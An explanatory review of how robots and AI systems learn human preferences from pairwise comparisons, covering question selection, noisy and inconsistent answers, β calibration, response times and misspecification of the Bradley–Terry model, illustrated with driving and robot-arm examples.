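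One method starts with 500,000 random pairs and keeps the 200 with the highest information gain. It then builds a batch from these one pair at a time, adding whichever pair best combines high information gain with being different from those already chosen. A simpler alternative finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one and repeats this until ten remain. In tests with 100 simulated users per task, the first method did best in four of the five tasks and the simpler one did best in the fifth.

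Choosing questions in batches took about 3 seconds of computing per question, compared with 36 seconds for driving and 146 for a simulated swimming robot when the system designed one question at a time. Part of the difference is that the slower method designed new trajectories, while the batch method chose from a ready-made pool. However, later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to earlier ones, so learning takes more questions overall.

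In a user study that chose questions with the simpler batch method and the older volume-removal score, ten people answered 150 questions on each of two simulated tasks. Learning to drive safely and sensibly took about 70 answers, and learning to toss an object reasonably took about 100. That is more than most people would put up with, although a newer score might have needed fewer. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

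### Starting from a demonstration

Another way to save questions is to begin with a better belief. Palan and colleagues derive it from the person's demonstration:

belief in w ∝ e^(β × w · Φ(demonstration))

Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely, and β sets how skilled the system assumes the person is. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions alone.

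More demonstrations don't always help. On the simulated arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. The arm is hard to control, and several poor demonstrations made the system more confident in the wrong weights. Palan and colleagues therefore tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks all three, and the winner stays for the next round. This helped most when the first demonstration was bad. In the driving task, the system then learned as much from 10 questions as the standard method did from far more than 25.

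A demonstration can also be good in some respects and careless in others. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may steer well clear of a laptop but forget about the person sitting next to it. The system then infers with high confidence that distance to people hardly matters, and it has to use its first questions to correct the mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes two remedies.

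The first is a more selective starting belief, called an informed prior. An existing statistical method identifies the features that the demonstrations neglected, and a language model flags features that are irrelevant to the task. The system keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the weights of irrelevant ones are near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them.

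The second remedy is to tell the person what the question is for. Before showing a pair, the robot explains that it is uncertain about, say, the distance to the person, and asks them to focus on that.

Merker and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of two kitchen tasks with one or two neglected features. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that each system rated highest. The informed prior beat the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, but this best case came from a single combination after four questions.

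Twelve people then answered questions with and without each remedy. Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload. However, the researchers told participants the robot's goals and showed them examples of good behaviour, so the study tested how well people could convey preferences they had been given, not their own. The system also received the correct list of neglected features, which a real robot would have to infer.

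In some simulations, explanations became harmful as the number of questions grew. If people consider only the distance to the person, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The weight for distance can then keep growing, and because the system limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights shrink. One participant noticed the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature. A sensible design would probably drop the explanations after the first few questions, but Merker and colleagues leave this for future work.

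### What the person sees while teaching

Choosing questions by information gain can make a robot seem to learn nothing, because the user keeps seeing behaviour they don't much like even as the system's estimate of their preferences improves. The options in a question must have nearly equal rewards under the current estimate, so that the user's answer is hard to predict, but must also differ as much as possible so that the user can easily tell them apart. The best trajectory rarely has an equally good but very different alternative, so the most informative questions tend to contain mediocre options.

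*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm for choosing which options to show the user. It builds on CMA-ES, a search method that generates a cloud of options, has the user rank a few of them and moves the cloud towards the favourites. The options improve over time, but those close to the centre of the cloud can look almost the same. CMA-ES-IG therefore divides the cloud into as many clusters as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each so that the options are distinct.

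In simulations with 100 users, each of whom ranked four options 30 times, which method was more accurate depended on the number of features. Accuracy was the agreement between the estimated and true weights, averaged over all the rounds, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

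With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also needed only 5 milliseconds to prepare a question, while information gain needed more than 6 seconds.

Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions, ranking three options at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG at 5.2 for how well the robot adapted to them, significantly higher than information gain at 4.5. They preferred it on this measure even though information gain should have been more accurate on these tasks, which had only four and six features. They found the two algorithms about equally easy to use. In their overall rankings, CMA-ES-IG came first, plain CMA-ES second and information gain last.

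The participants were a small convenience sample of university students, and their ratings concern the teaching process more than the quality of the final behaviour. Still, a user who sees no progress may give up before the system has learned enough. This problem is probably more serious for exoskeletons, whose users have to walk with every mediocre option.

### Asking only when a decision depends on it

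Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the system does next. An alternative is to estimate how much asking a question first would improve the system's next decision.

If the three candidates are equally likely, drive A has an expected reward of 1.2 and drive B 1.3, so the car would choose B. If it asks first, it can switch to A when the passenger prefers A, and the expected reward of its choice rises to 1.5. The question is therefore worth 0.2 points of reward. If a slow lorry blocked the road and made drive A impossible, the answer would still provide 0.17 bits of information, but it could not change the car's choice this time.

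Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use this idea in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* to decide when a car should ask a question during a journey. They first train the car's software for many different preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, the car asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a threshold. For instance, a car stuck behind a slower one might ask whether to brake or overtake on the right. The passenger compares two immediate actions instead of two complete trajectories.

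In an online driving simulation, 22 people tried this method and two alternatives for five drives each. One alternative asked at random moments, and the other asked whenever the system was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

| | Value of the answer | Random timing | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Immediately repeated questions | 0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
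| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 11.3% | 14.7% |

The researchers tuned the methods in advance to ask similar numbers of questions, so the small reduction in questions relative to random timing matters less than the better driving. The uncertainty-based method did badly because it asked the same question again at the next step whenever an answer did not resolve the uncertainty.

Myers and colleagues consider only the current decision in their calculation and assume that no more questions will follow. Their method may therefore skip a question whose answer would help on many later journeys. It also needs an immediate answer, which could be difficult or even dangerous to give in city traffic. The method seems to suit occasional corrections to a system that has already learned the person's main preferences.

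### Comparisons without questions

People also reveal preferences without being asked. Someone who stops a robot arm and guides it along a different path presumably prefers the new path to the one the robot was about to take. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) turns such corrections into pairs. The data come from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and include 876 corrections.

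Each correction provides two kinds of pairs. For the movement after the intervention, the method compares the corrected path with the planned one at 30 matching points and counts the corrected path as better at each. For the movement before it, the method assumes the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so it counts each moment as better than the next. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested the assumption that the behaviour first improved and then got worse, but this gave poorer results.

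The researchers used the learned rewards to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict when the person would intervene. Pairs from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the goal. Pairs from before it were particularly good for predicting the timing, with predictions typically off by about a second. Combining both kinds of pairs worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

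These results show that corrections contain usable comparisons, but they don't show how many questions corrections could replace. The study did not use the learned rewards to control a robot. Training also required the true goal of each task, which a robot in someone's home would not know. From corrections, the system learns only about behaviour bad enough to make someone intervene, and a passenger who finds a ride slightly too rough may never touch the controls.

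A more radical option is to let an AI model answer the questions. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can make thousands of comparisons without fatigue. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used one such model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to train a simulated robot arm. The model ranked sets of two to five images of the arm's attempts by how much progress they showed. The study compared several ways of collecting and using these rankings, each with five training runs per task.

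After training, the arms opened a drawer in 74 to 92% of attempts, depending on the method, compared with 86% for a reference policy that did not depend on the model's judgement. They did much worse at closing a door (39 to 54%, against 100% for the reference) and pressing a button (7 to 45%, against 88%). To get even these results, the researchers had to adjust the camera angles and make the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. A smaller model they tried on another task produced no successful policies.

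Katkuri and colleagues gave the model a description of each goal and of what counted as progress, such as how far the drawer was open. The labels the robot learns from therefore reflect the researchers' goal as the model interprets it. That is fine for a drawer, since everyone agrees on what "open" means. But if the model had to compare two car rides using the same description for Alice and Bob, the two passengers with opposite tastes, it would have no basis for giving them different answers.

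Adding a description of Bob to the instructions might help, but Bob would then have to explain how much speed he would give up for a smoother bend, and comparisons were meant to spare him from explaining this. Machine-supplied labels seem more useful for teaching a robot what nearly all users want, such as not dropping the cup. The robot could then ask Bob about the choices on which people differ.

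### When random questions do nearly as well

Choosing questions carefully is only worthwhile if it gains much more information than asking random ones, as it does in the three-candidate example. If a program picked the speeds and gaps of both drives at random, a question would gain about 0.03 bits on average, roughly a ninth of what C and D provide. In many random pairs, the two drives are nearly identical. In many others, one drive is both faster and keeps a larger gap, so all three passengers would tend to choose it.

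This also suggests that random questions should be good enough when an engineer has prepared a small set of drives with clear trade-offs, because almost any pair will be informative. Careful selection also matters less when answers are easy to collect. Katkuri and colleagues picked their images at random and suggest that active selection may be optional. However, they did not compare the two methods, so their results don't show how much active selection would have added.

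In studies that compare selected questions with random ones, the benefit of selection depends on what researchers measure. In the batch study by Bıyık and colleagues, learning was clearly slower with random questions because many were redundant. In the mini-golf experiment from the previous section, random questions led to a worse final shot. But in the simulations that introduced information gain, users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to the questions it selected than to random ones. They gave far fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, which had produced unusually hard questions.

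Active selection can also fail because of a poor search. In the batch study, the method that designed one question at a time performed poorly in two tasks because it could not find good trajectories. The results of Dennler and colleagues suggest that information gain loses much of its accuracy with 16 or more features.

Most of these tests used simulated users who follow an assumed choice model, often the same one that the system uses to score its questions. This favours active selection. With a real person, the system may choose a question because the model predicts it will be easy, even though the person finds it hard.

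## Noisy and inconsistent answers

A passenger who prefers drive A will sometimes answer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this depends only on the difference between the two drives' rewards. In practice, wrong answers have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Some inconsistent answers are slips. A passenger comparing two drives may press the wrong button or mix up which drive was A, even when one is clearly better. Other inconsistencies occur because the drives are too alike to tell apart. Psychologists measure this limit as the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that people can detect reliably, which usually means 75% of the time. Exoskeleton users, for example, cannot base their answers on an energy saving too small to feel. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* measured the just noticeable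 difference for users' sense of how much energy they were burning.

Fatigue and memory probably matter more for drives and gaits than for short video clips, because the person experiences the options one after the other. A tired passenger may stop paying attention, and by the end of the second drive, they have partly forgotten the first. Order can also bias the answer, because a rough first drive may make the second seem smoother than it would on its own. If the system randomises the order, the bias no longer favours one kind of drive, but the answers remain less reliable.

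A passenger may also notice the difference but not care about it. If the system requires a choice anyway, it records a preference that doesn't exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from a dataset of chatbot ratings, in which one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### How often people contradict themselves

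Asking someone the same question twice directly measures their consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the remaining cases were reversals, and others may have been switches to "about the same".

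People are also inconsistent when they compare pictures. In *Common Visual Preference for Curved Contours in Humans and Great Apes*, people saw each pair twice and chose the same picture 76.5% of the time when the two showed different things, but 68.9% when they differed only in contour. Raters in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) agreed with their own earlier answers 90.5% of the time, but they had written rules for picking the winner, so their task was closer to grading than to stating a preference.

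People seem less consistent about exoskeletons. El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023), in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, had 14 people walk for three minutes in each of about ten ankle-exoskeleton settings and then repeat the series. After each walk, each person marked their comfort on a line that also showed their previous mark. The directions of change from the previous mark (up, down or none) matched between the two rounds in 48% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. Excluding cases in which someone marked no change, they matched in 60%, compared with about half expected by chance.

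Fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, because comfort didn't fall steadily during the session. Some participants said they felt a difference at first but could no longer feel it by the end of the walk, so they may have adapted to each setting. El Husaini and colleagues note that people chose more reliably in earlier preference studies, and in some of those they chose after only a few steps. Shorter trials may therefore give more consistent answers, but they measure first impressions of a device the user will wear for hours.

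Other studies check each answer against a ranking inferred from the same person's answers, which makes people look more consistent. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), only 3.3% of researchers' choices between publication venues contradicted their own ranking. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), 83 to 89% of each person's choices between written arguments agreed with their ranking. But each person saw only 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so a text appeared fewer than three times on average, and the ranking could easily be adjusted to fit the answers.

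The choice model predicts how often people repeat a choice. If someone picks their favourite with probability q each time, they make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². The speed lover from the earlier example, who picks drive A 77% of the time, would repeat a choice about 65% of the time, which is close to the rates for people comparing chatbot answers and pictures.

### How much to trust one answer

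The rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the difference in reward in the choice model, determines how much each answer changes the system's estimate of the person's preferences. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the option with the higher reward. Many systems leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The table shows the effect of different values of β in the speed-and-gap example, where each of the three candidates starts with a probability of 33% and the passenger answers B once.

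| Assumed β | Chance that the speed lover picks B | Belief in (2, 0), speed only | Belief in (0, 2), gap only | Belief in (1, 1), both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| 1 | 23% | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.15% | 62% | 38% |
| 5, with 10% random answers | 5.2% | 3.2% | 59% | 38% |

Suppose the passenger cares only about speed but pressed B by accident. At β = 5, the system has almost ruled out the speed-only candidate after one question. If it repeats the pair and the passenger answers correctly every time, that candidate becomes the most probable after six more answers.

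The last row makes a small change to the model. It assumes that the passenger answers at random 10% of the time and follows the β = 5 rule otherwise:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(5 × (R(A) − R(B))) + 0.1 × 0.5

Recovery now takes three correct answers instead of six. Lowering β mainly makes errors more likely on close pairs, whereas this change allows for errors on any pair, including obvious ones. Every answer now has a probability between 5% and 95%, so no single answer can change the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of 19.

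Too much caution also slows learning. Suppose the passenger cares only about the gap and picks B every time. At β = 5, one answer makes the speed-only candidate at least 100 times less likely than the gap-only one. At β = 1 it takes four answers, and at β = 0.2 it takes 18, which is more than many users will give. With β = 5 and 10% random answers, it takes two. Allowing for occasional slips therefore seems a better default than assuming the person is unreliable about everything.

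### Estimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a system should measure β instead of assuming it. Their simulated people moved through a grid of coloured squares and gave demonstrations, comparisons or commands to stop. In an initial calibration phase, each simulated person answered five queries under each of four reward functions that the system already knew. The system chose the β that best explained those answers and then used it to learn an unknown reward.

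Measuring β helped most when people were unreliable. Overestimating it did much more harm than underestimating it, so a system that has to guess β should guess low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with a proof. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes, but the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

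The best β also depends on the type of feedback. In a study with seven people, the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, while the comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but barely helped with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the system could choose which type of feedback to request, because a system that overestimates people's skill at the controls asks for too many demonstrations.

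Calibrating β by assigning people a preference is harder for personal taste. Anyone can pretend to like red squares, but Bob cannot judge a ride as if he never got carsick. People may also answer more reliably when they follow a stated rule than when they consult their own feelings. If so, the measured β would be too high, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

The system can instead learn β along with the weights. In an appendix to their paper on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues treat β as another unknown in the belief. This works only if something else fixes the scale of the weights, because the system cannot separate β from that scale using the answers alone. The estimate will also be rough with only a dozen answers.

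### Letting people say "about equal"

If two drives seem equally good, the passenger could say so instead of guessing. Bıyık and colleagues add this option with a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person notices. With β = 1, the probabilities become

P(A) = σ(R(A) − R(B) − δ)

P(B) = σ(R(B) − R(A) − δ)

and "about equal" takes whatever probability is left. At δ = 0 nothing is left, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model again. At δ = 1, the speed lover would call drives A and B equal 35% of the time, the gap lover 32% and the balanced passenger 46%. After one such answer, belief in the balanced candidate rises from 33% to 41%. Without the option, the system needed two contradictory answers to reach 43%.

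In their simulations, the option reduced the number of wrong answers. It also helped volume removal, the older way of choosing questions, because a pair of identical drives no longer gets the highest score. Their studies with real people did not offer the option, so these results depend on simulated users who apply δ exactly as in the formula.

People differ widely in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some annotators never declared a tie and others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who used ties more often agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper suggests that their ties hid real differences in quality, although these annotators could also have had weaker or less typical tastes. In either case, a single δ for everybody would fit many of them poorly.

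Designers also have to decide how much a tie should count. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) let people label two robot states as equivalent and gave those labels their own weight in training. A tie was often the right answer in their study. For example, the robot's distance from the stove makes no difference if the stove is off.

### Asking again

Repeating a question protects against slips. If a passenger answers correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is correct about 90% of the time. But this takes three times as many questions, and asking about a different pair instead of repeating one would usually also reveal something about other trade-offs.

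Repeating a few questions may be more useful for checking how reliable somebody is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring paid annotators this way, by having them label some items twice, so that no expert has to mark their work. This is less practical for a single passenger. If three questions are each asked twice, someone who is right 80% of the time has a 31% chance of giving matching answers on all three, so a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability.

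Repeating a question also won't reveal errors that people make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator may give the same answer every time while judging the wrong quality.

### Timing the answer

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to extract more from each comparison. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold on one side. The person then answers. A more careful person has a higher threshold, a. If d is the difference in reward between A and B, then

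P(A preferred to B) = σ(2 × a × d)

average decision time = (a / d) × tanh(a × d)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with β = 2a, so the timing model adds to the usual one without contradicting it. With a = 1 and time in arbitrary units, it gives these values:

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
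|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.987 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

When preferences are strong, the choices are almost identical, but one choice takes half as long as the other. For weak preferences, the times are nearly the same, and the choices are more informative.

Timing could also help with the unknown scale of the reward, since choices alone determine only the product a × d. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals d / a. Multiplying this ratio by a × d gives d². Comparing Alice with Bob this way still requires assuming that their random fluctuations are equally large.

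The researchers fitted the model to people in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then simulated further answers from them. With the same total time for questions, the system identified the favourite option more often when it used response times. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and did no harm when they were weak. Because the simulation assumes that timing reflects preference, the test does not show how well the method works when real people are distracted.

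Later work has applied the idea to reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong each preference is, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in its setting, choices alone cannot always adapt a model to a new user, but choices with response times can. Both kinds of system suit options that people can read or watch on a screen. A passenger comparing two drives, however, may decide halfway through the second, and the system would not know when the decision began.

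### Simulated teachers and label filters

Most tests of how well a method tolerates errors use programs instead of people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with simulated teachers that know the true reward but answer imperfectly. One follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fifth calls close pairs equal.

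The two leading methods of the time did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. On a simulated four-legged robot, they learned more from teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties than from one who always picked the better clip. The benchmark's error types remain in use, for example in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026).

Several later methods try to find the wrong labels. *RIME* (2024) compares each answer with the reward model's prediction and may remove or reverse the answer if the model gave it a very low probability. It performed well with up to 30% of labels flipped. TREND (2025), in which three reward models select clean labels for one another, handled up to 40% but also needed demonstrations.

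*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents a method that learns a summary of the behaviour people preferred, without judging individual labels, and rewards new behaviour for resembling that summary. One wrong label should therefore have little effect. The method performed significantly better than earlier ones across a range of error rates (p < 0.01).

The benefit of a robust method can disappear as errors increase. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method that learns hidden safety costs from comparisons, and measures how far the learned costs are from the true ones. In robot navigation, the distance was 16.8 with clean labels, compared with 42.7 for a standard Bradley–Terry method. With 10% label errors it was 36.8 compared with 60.1, but with 30% the new method was slightly worse, at 82.8 compared with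 79.6. In driving, the two methods had similar distances at every error rate.

These filters suit large datasets. With only a dozen answers from one passenger, the reward model's predictions are unreliable, and a surprising answer may be the one that corrects them. Assuming that 10% of answers are random is safer because it reduces the influence of a surprising answer without discarding it.

A system can also filter answers by how strongly people say they prefer one option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped all the "slightly better" answers after finding them inconsistent, which left 291 of 673 preferences. The remaining answers are more reliable, but this filtering also removes comparisons between options a person finds nearly equal, which show how much of one feature they would trade for another.

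### Why human errors are harder than random ones

Suppose a system collects 1,000 comparisons of drives, and 100 of them involve a sharp bend near the start. If people err at random 10% of the time, about ten of those 100 answers will be wrong, and the 90 correct answers will outweigh them. If people instead forget the bend by the end of the drive, all 100 answers could be wrong while every other answer is right. The overall error rate would still be 10%, but more comparisons of the same kind would make the system more confident that bends don't matter.

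In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this difference with RIME on three simulated walking and running robots. They compared random flips with eight patterns of errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. At an error rate of 10%, the concentrated errors led to worse behaviour than random flips in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and pattern. At 40%, one running robot scored 309 with random flips, but 2 when the errors fell on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain.

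RIME also often lost its advantage. On the running robot, at least one method without a filter beat it in 94% of the tests. A filter flags answers that disagree with the reward model, so it misses wrong answers that match a consistent mistake the model has already learned.

Some concentrated errors are less harmful than random ones. A small vision-language model answered wrongly 46% of the time when asked which of two images showed a better-balanced pole, yet a program trained on its answers scored −201, where zero is best. With the same share of random errors, the score was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Li and colleagues designed the other error patterns themselves and leave to future studies the question of how often people produce them.

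Human data suggest that many of people's errors are not random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels in two datasets of a simulated robot hand contradicted the engineers' reward 60% and 55% of the time. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time. The labellers were probably judging something that the engineers' formula did not measure. If so, a filter that changed their answers to match the formula would remove the preferences the system was meant to learn.

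Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale, so their errors did not cancel out. Some annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but the researchers have not yet tested whether a reward model trained on the remaining answers would be better.

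## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Random slips average out if a passenger answers enough questions, but errors caused by a false assumption about how the passenger chooses do not, because the system uses that assumption to interpret every answer. Statisticians call this **misspecification**, a mismatch between the system's model and how the person actually values or chooses. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per drive explains all of a passenger's choices, and that assumption can fail in several ways.

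### What the Bradley–Terry model can represent

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the answers and ask when any set of rewards could have produced them. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when each option has a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

odds of A over B = h(A) / h(B)

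The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, and the reward is the logarithm of h.

Under this condition, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a passenger picks A over B 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3. If they also pick B over C 70% of the time, the odds of picking A over C must be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.44, which is a probability of 84%. A passenger could reasonably pick A over C 70% or 95% of the time instead, but then no reward function would reproduce their choices exactly.

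The condition can also hold because of how the data are generated. If a process independently draws each winner from one pool of options and each loser from another, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and an option's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A developer can arrange this by pairing replies from a good language model with replies from a bad one, but making each winning reply by editing the losing one breaks the independence, and the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong. Nothing guarantees that the model holds when a passenger compares drives.

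### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues also prove what happens if someone fits the model anyway. With enough data, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. The distance for one pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability and q the predicted one, it is

p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

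which is zero when p and q are equal. The fit minimises the average of these distances, and each pair counts in proportion to how often the system showed it.

Suppose a passenger has cyclic preferences among three drives, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. This could happen if a different property stands out in each pair, such as speed in the first, smoothness in the second and the gap to the car ahead in the third. If the system shows all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three drives the same reward. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, and collecting more answers does not reduce the error.

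If the system shows some pairs more than others, the same passenger appears to have a favourite:

| Share of questions (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Fitted reward of A | of B | of C | Drive the car picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | No favourite |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | A |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A |
| None, 50%, 50% | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | B |
| 50%, none, 50% | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 | C |

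In the third row, the model predicts that the passenger would pick A over C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. The model fits the answers perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from the data.

When the model is false, the choice of questions affects what the system learns, whereas otherwise it would affect only how fast the system learns. This complicates active learning, because a system that picks pairs by information gain concentrates on those it is uncertain about under its current belief, which may be mistaken. Two cars with different rules for choosing questions could learn different rewards from the same person and become equally confident in them. Setting aside a few randomly chosen pairs as a test seems an easy precaution, because it shows how well the learned reward predicts answers to questions the system did not select.

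The errors are often less serious than in the cycle. For the passenger who picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time, the fitted model predicts 64%, 64% and 76% if each pair is compared equally often. These probabilities are wrong, but the drives are still in the right order, which is enough for the car to pick the best of the three. Strong cycles may also be uncommon. In the study of publication venues described earlier, researchers rarely contradicted their own rankings.

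Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory with artificial data, some from a Bradley–Terry model and some from an altered version with the same best fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

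### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, some sets of comparisons are much more informative than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that matter. The **margin** is the difference in reward between the two options in a pair. If it is large, a moderate error in the estimated rewards will not reverse the order of the options. **Connectivity** measures how well the compared pairs link all the options the system will later have to rank.

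Suppose a passenger compares city drives with each other and motorway drives with each other, but never a city drive with a motorway drive. If each drive has a separate reward, the answers can't show whether the best city drive is better than the worst motorway drive, and connectivity is zero. With a linear reward, connectivity is zero when some change to the weights would leave the probability of every answer the same. Asking about drives A and B repeatedly in the earlier example had this problem.

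In simulations with 16 options, spacing the rewards out evenly while keeping their order made the learned ranking more accurate, mostly when data were scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing options to raise connectivity helped only if the margins were already large enough.

The researchers then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of language-model replies or online posts, and tested the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to AI assistants.

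| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, so they cover few of the differences that matter in the test. SHP has the smallest margins but beats both, which suggests that its better coverage helped. But there are only four datasets, and HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF without being more accurate. For a car, this probably means asking about the kinds of trips it will make, because a passenger's answers about motorways may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven through a town.

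### Judging the reward or the decision

Most systems that learn from short clips assume that people add up the reward within each clip, called the **partial return**, and tend to prefer the clip with the larger total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge clips by something else. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip shows no damage, so it has the higher partial return, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

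Their alternative is **regret**, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on. Suppose each step costs 1 point until a robot reaches its goal, and the robot starts four steps away, so V(start) is −4. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It loses 2 points and ends with V = −2, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. In the other clip, it takes two steps away, loses the same 2 points and ends with V = −6, so its regret is 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose between these clips at random. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first 98% of the time.

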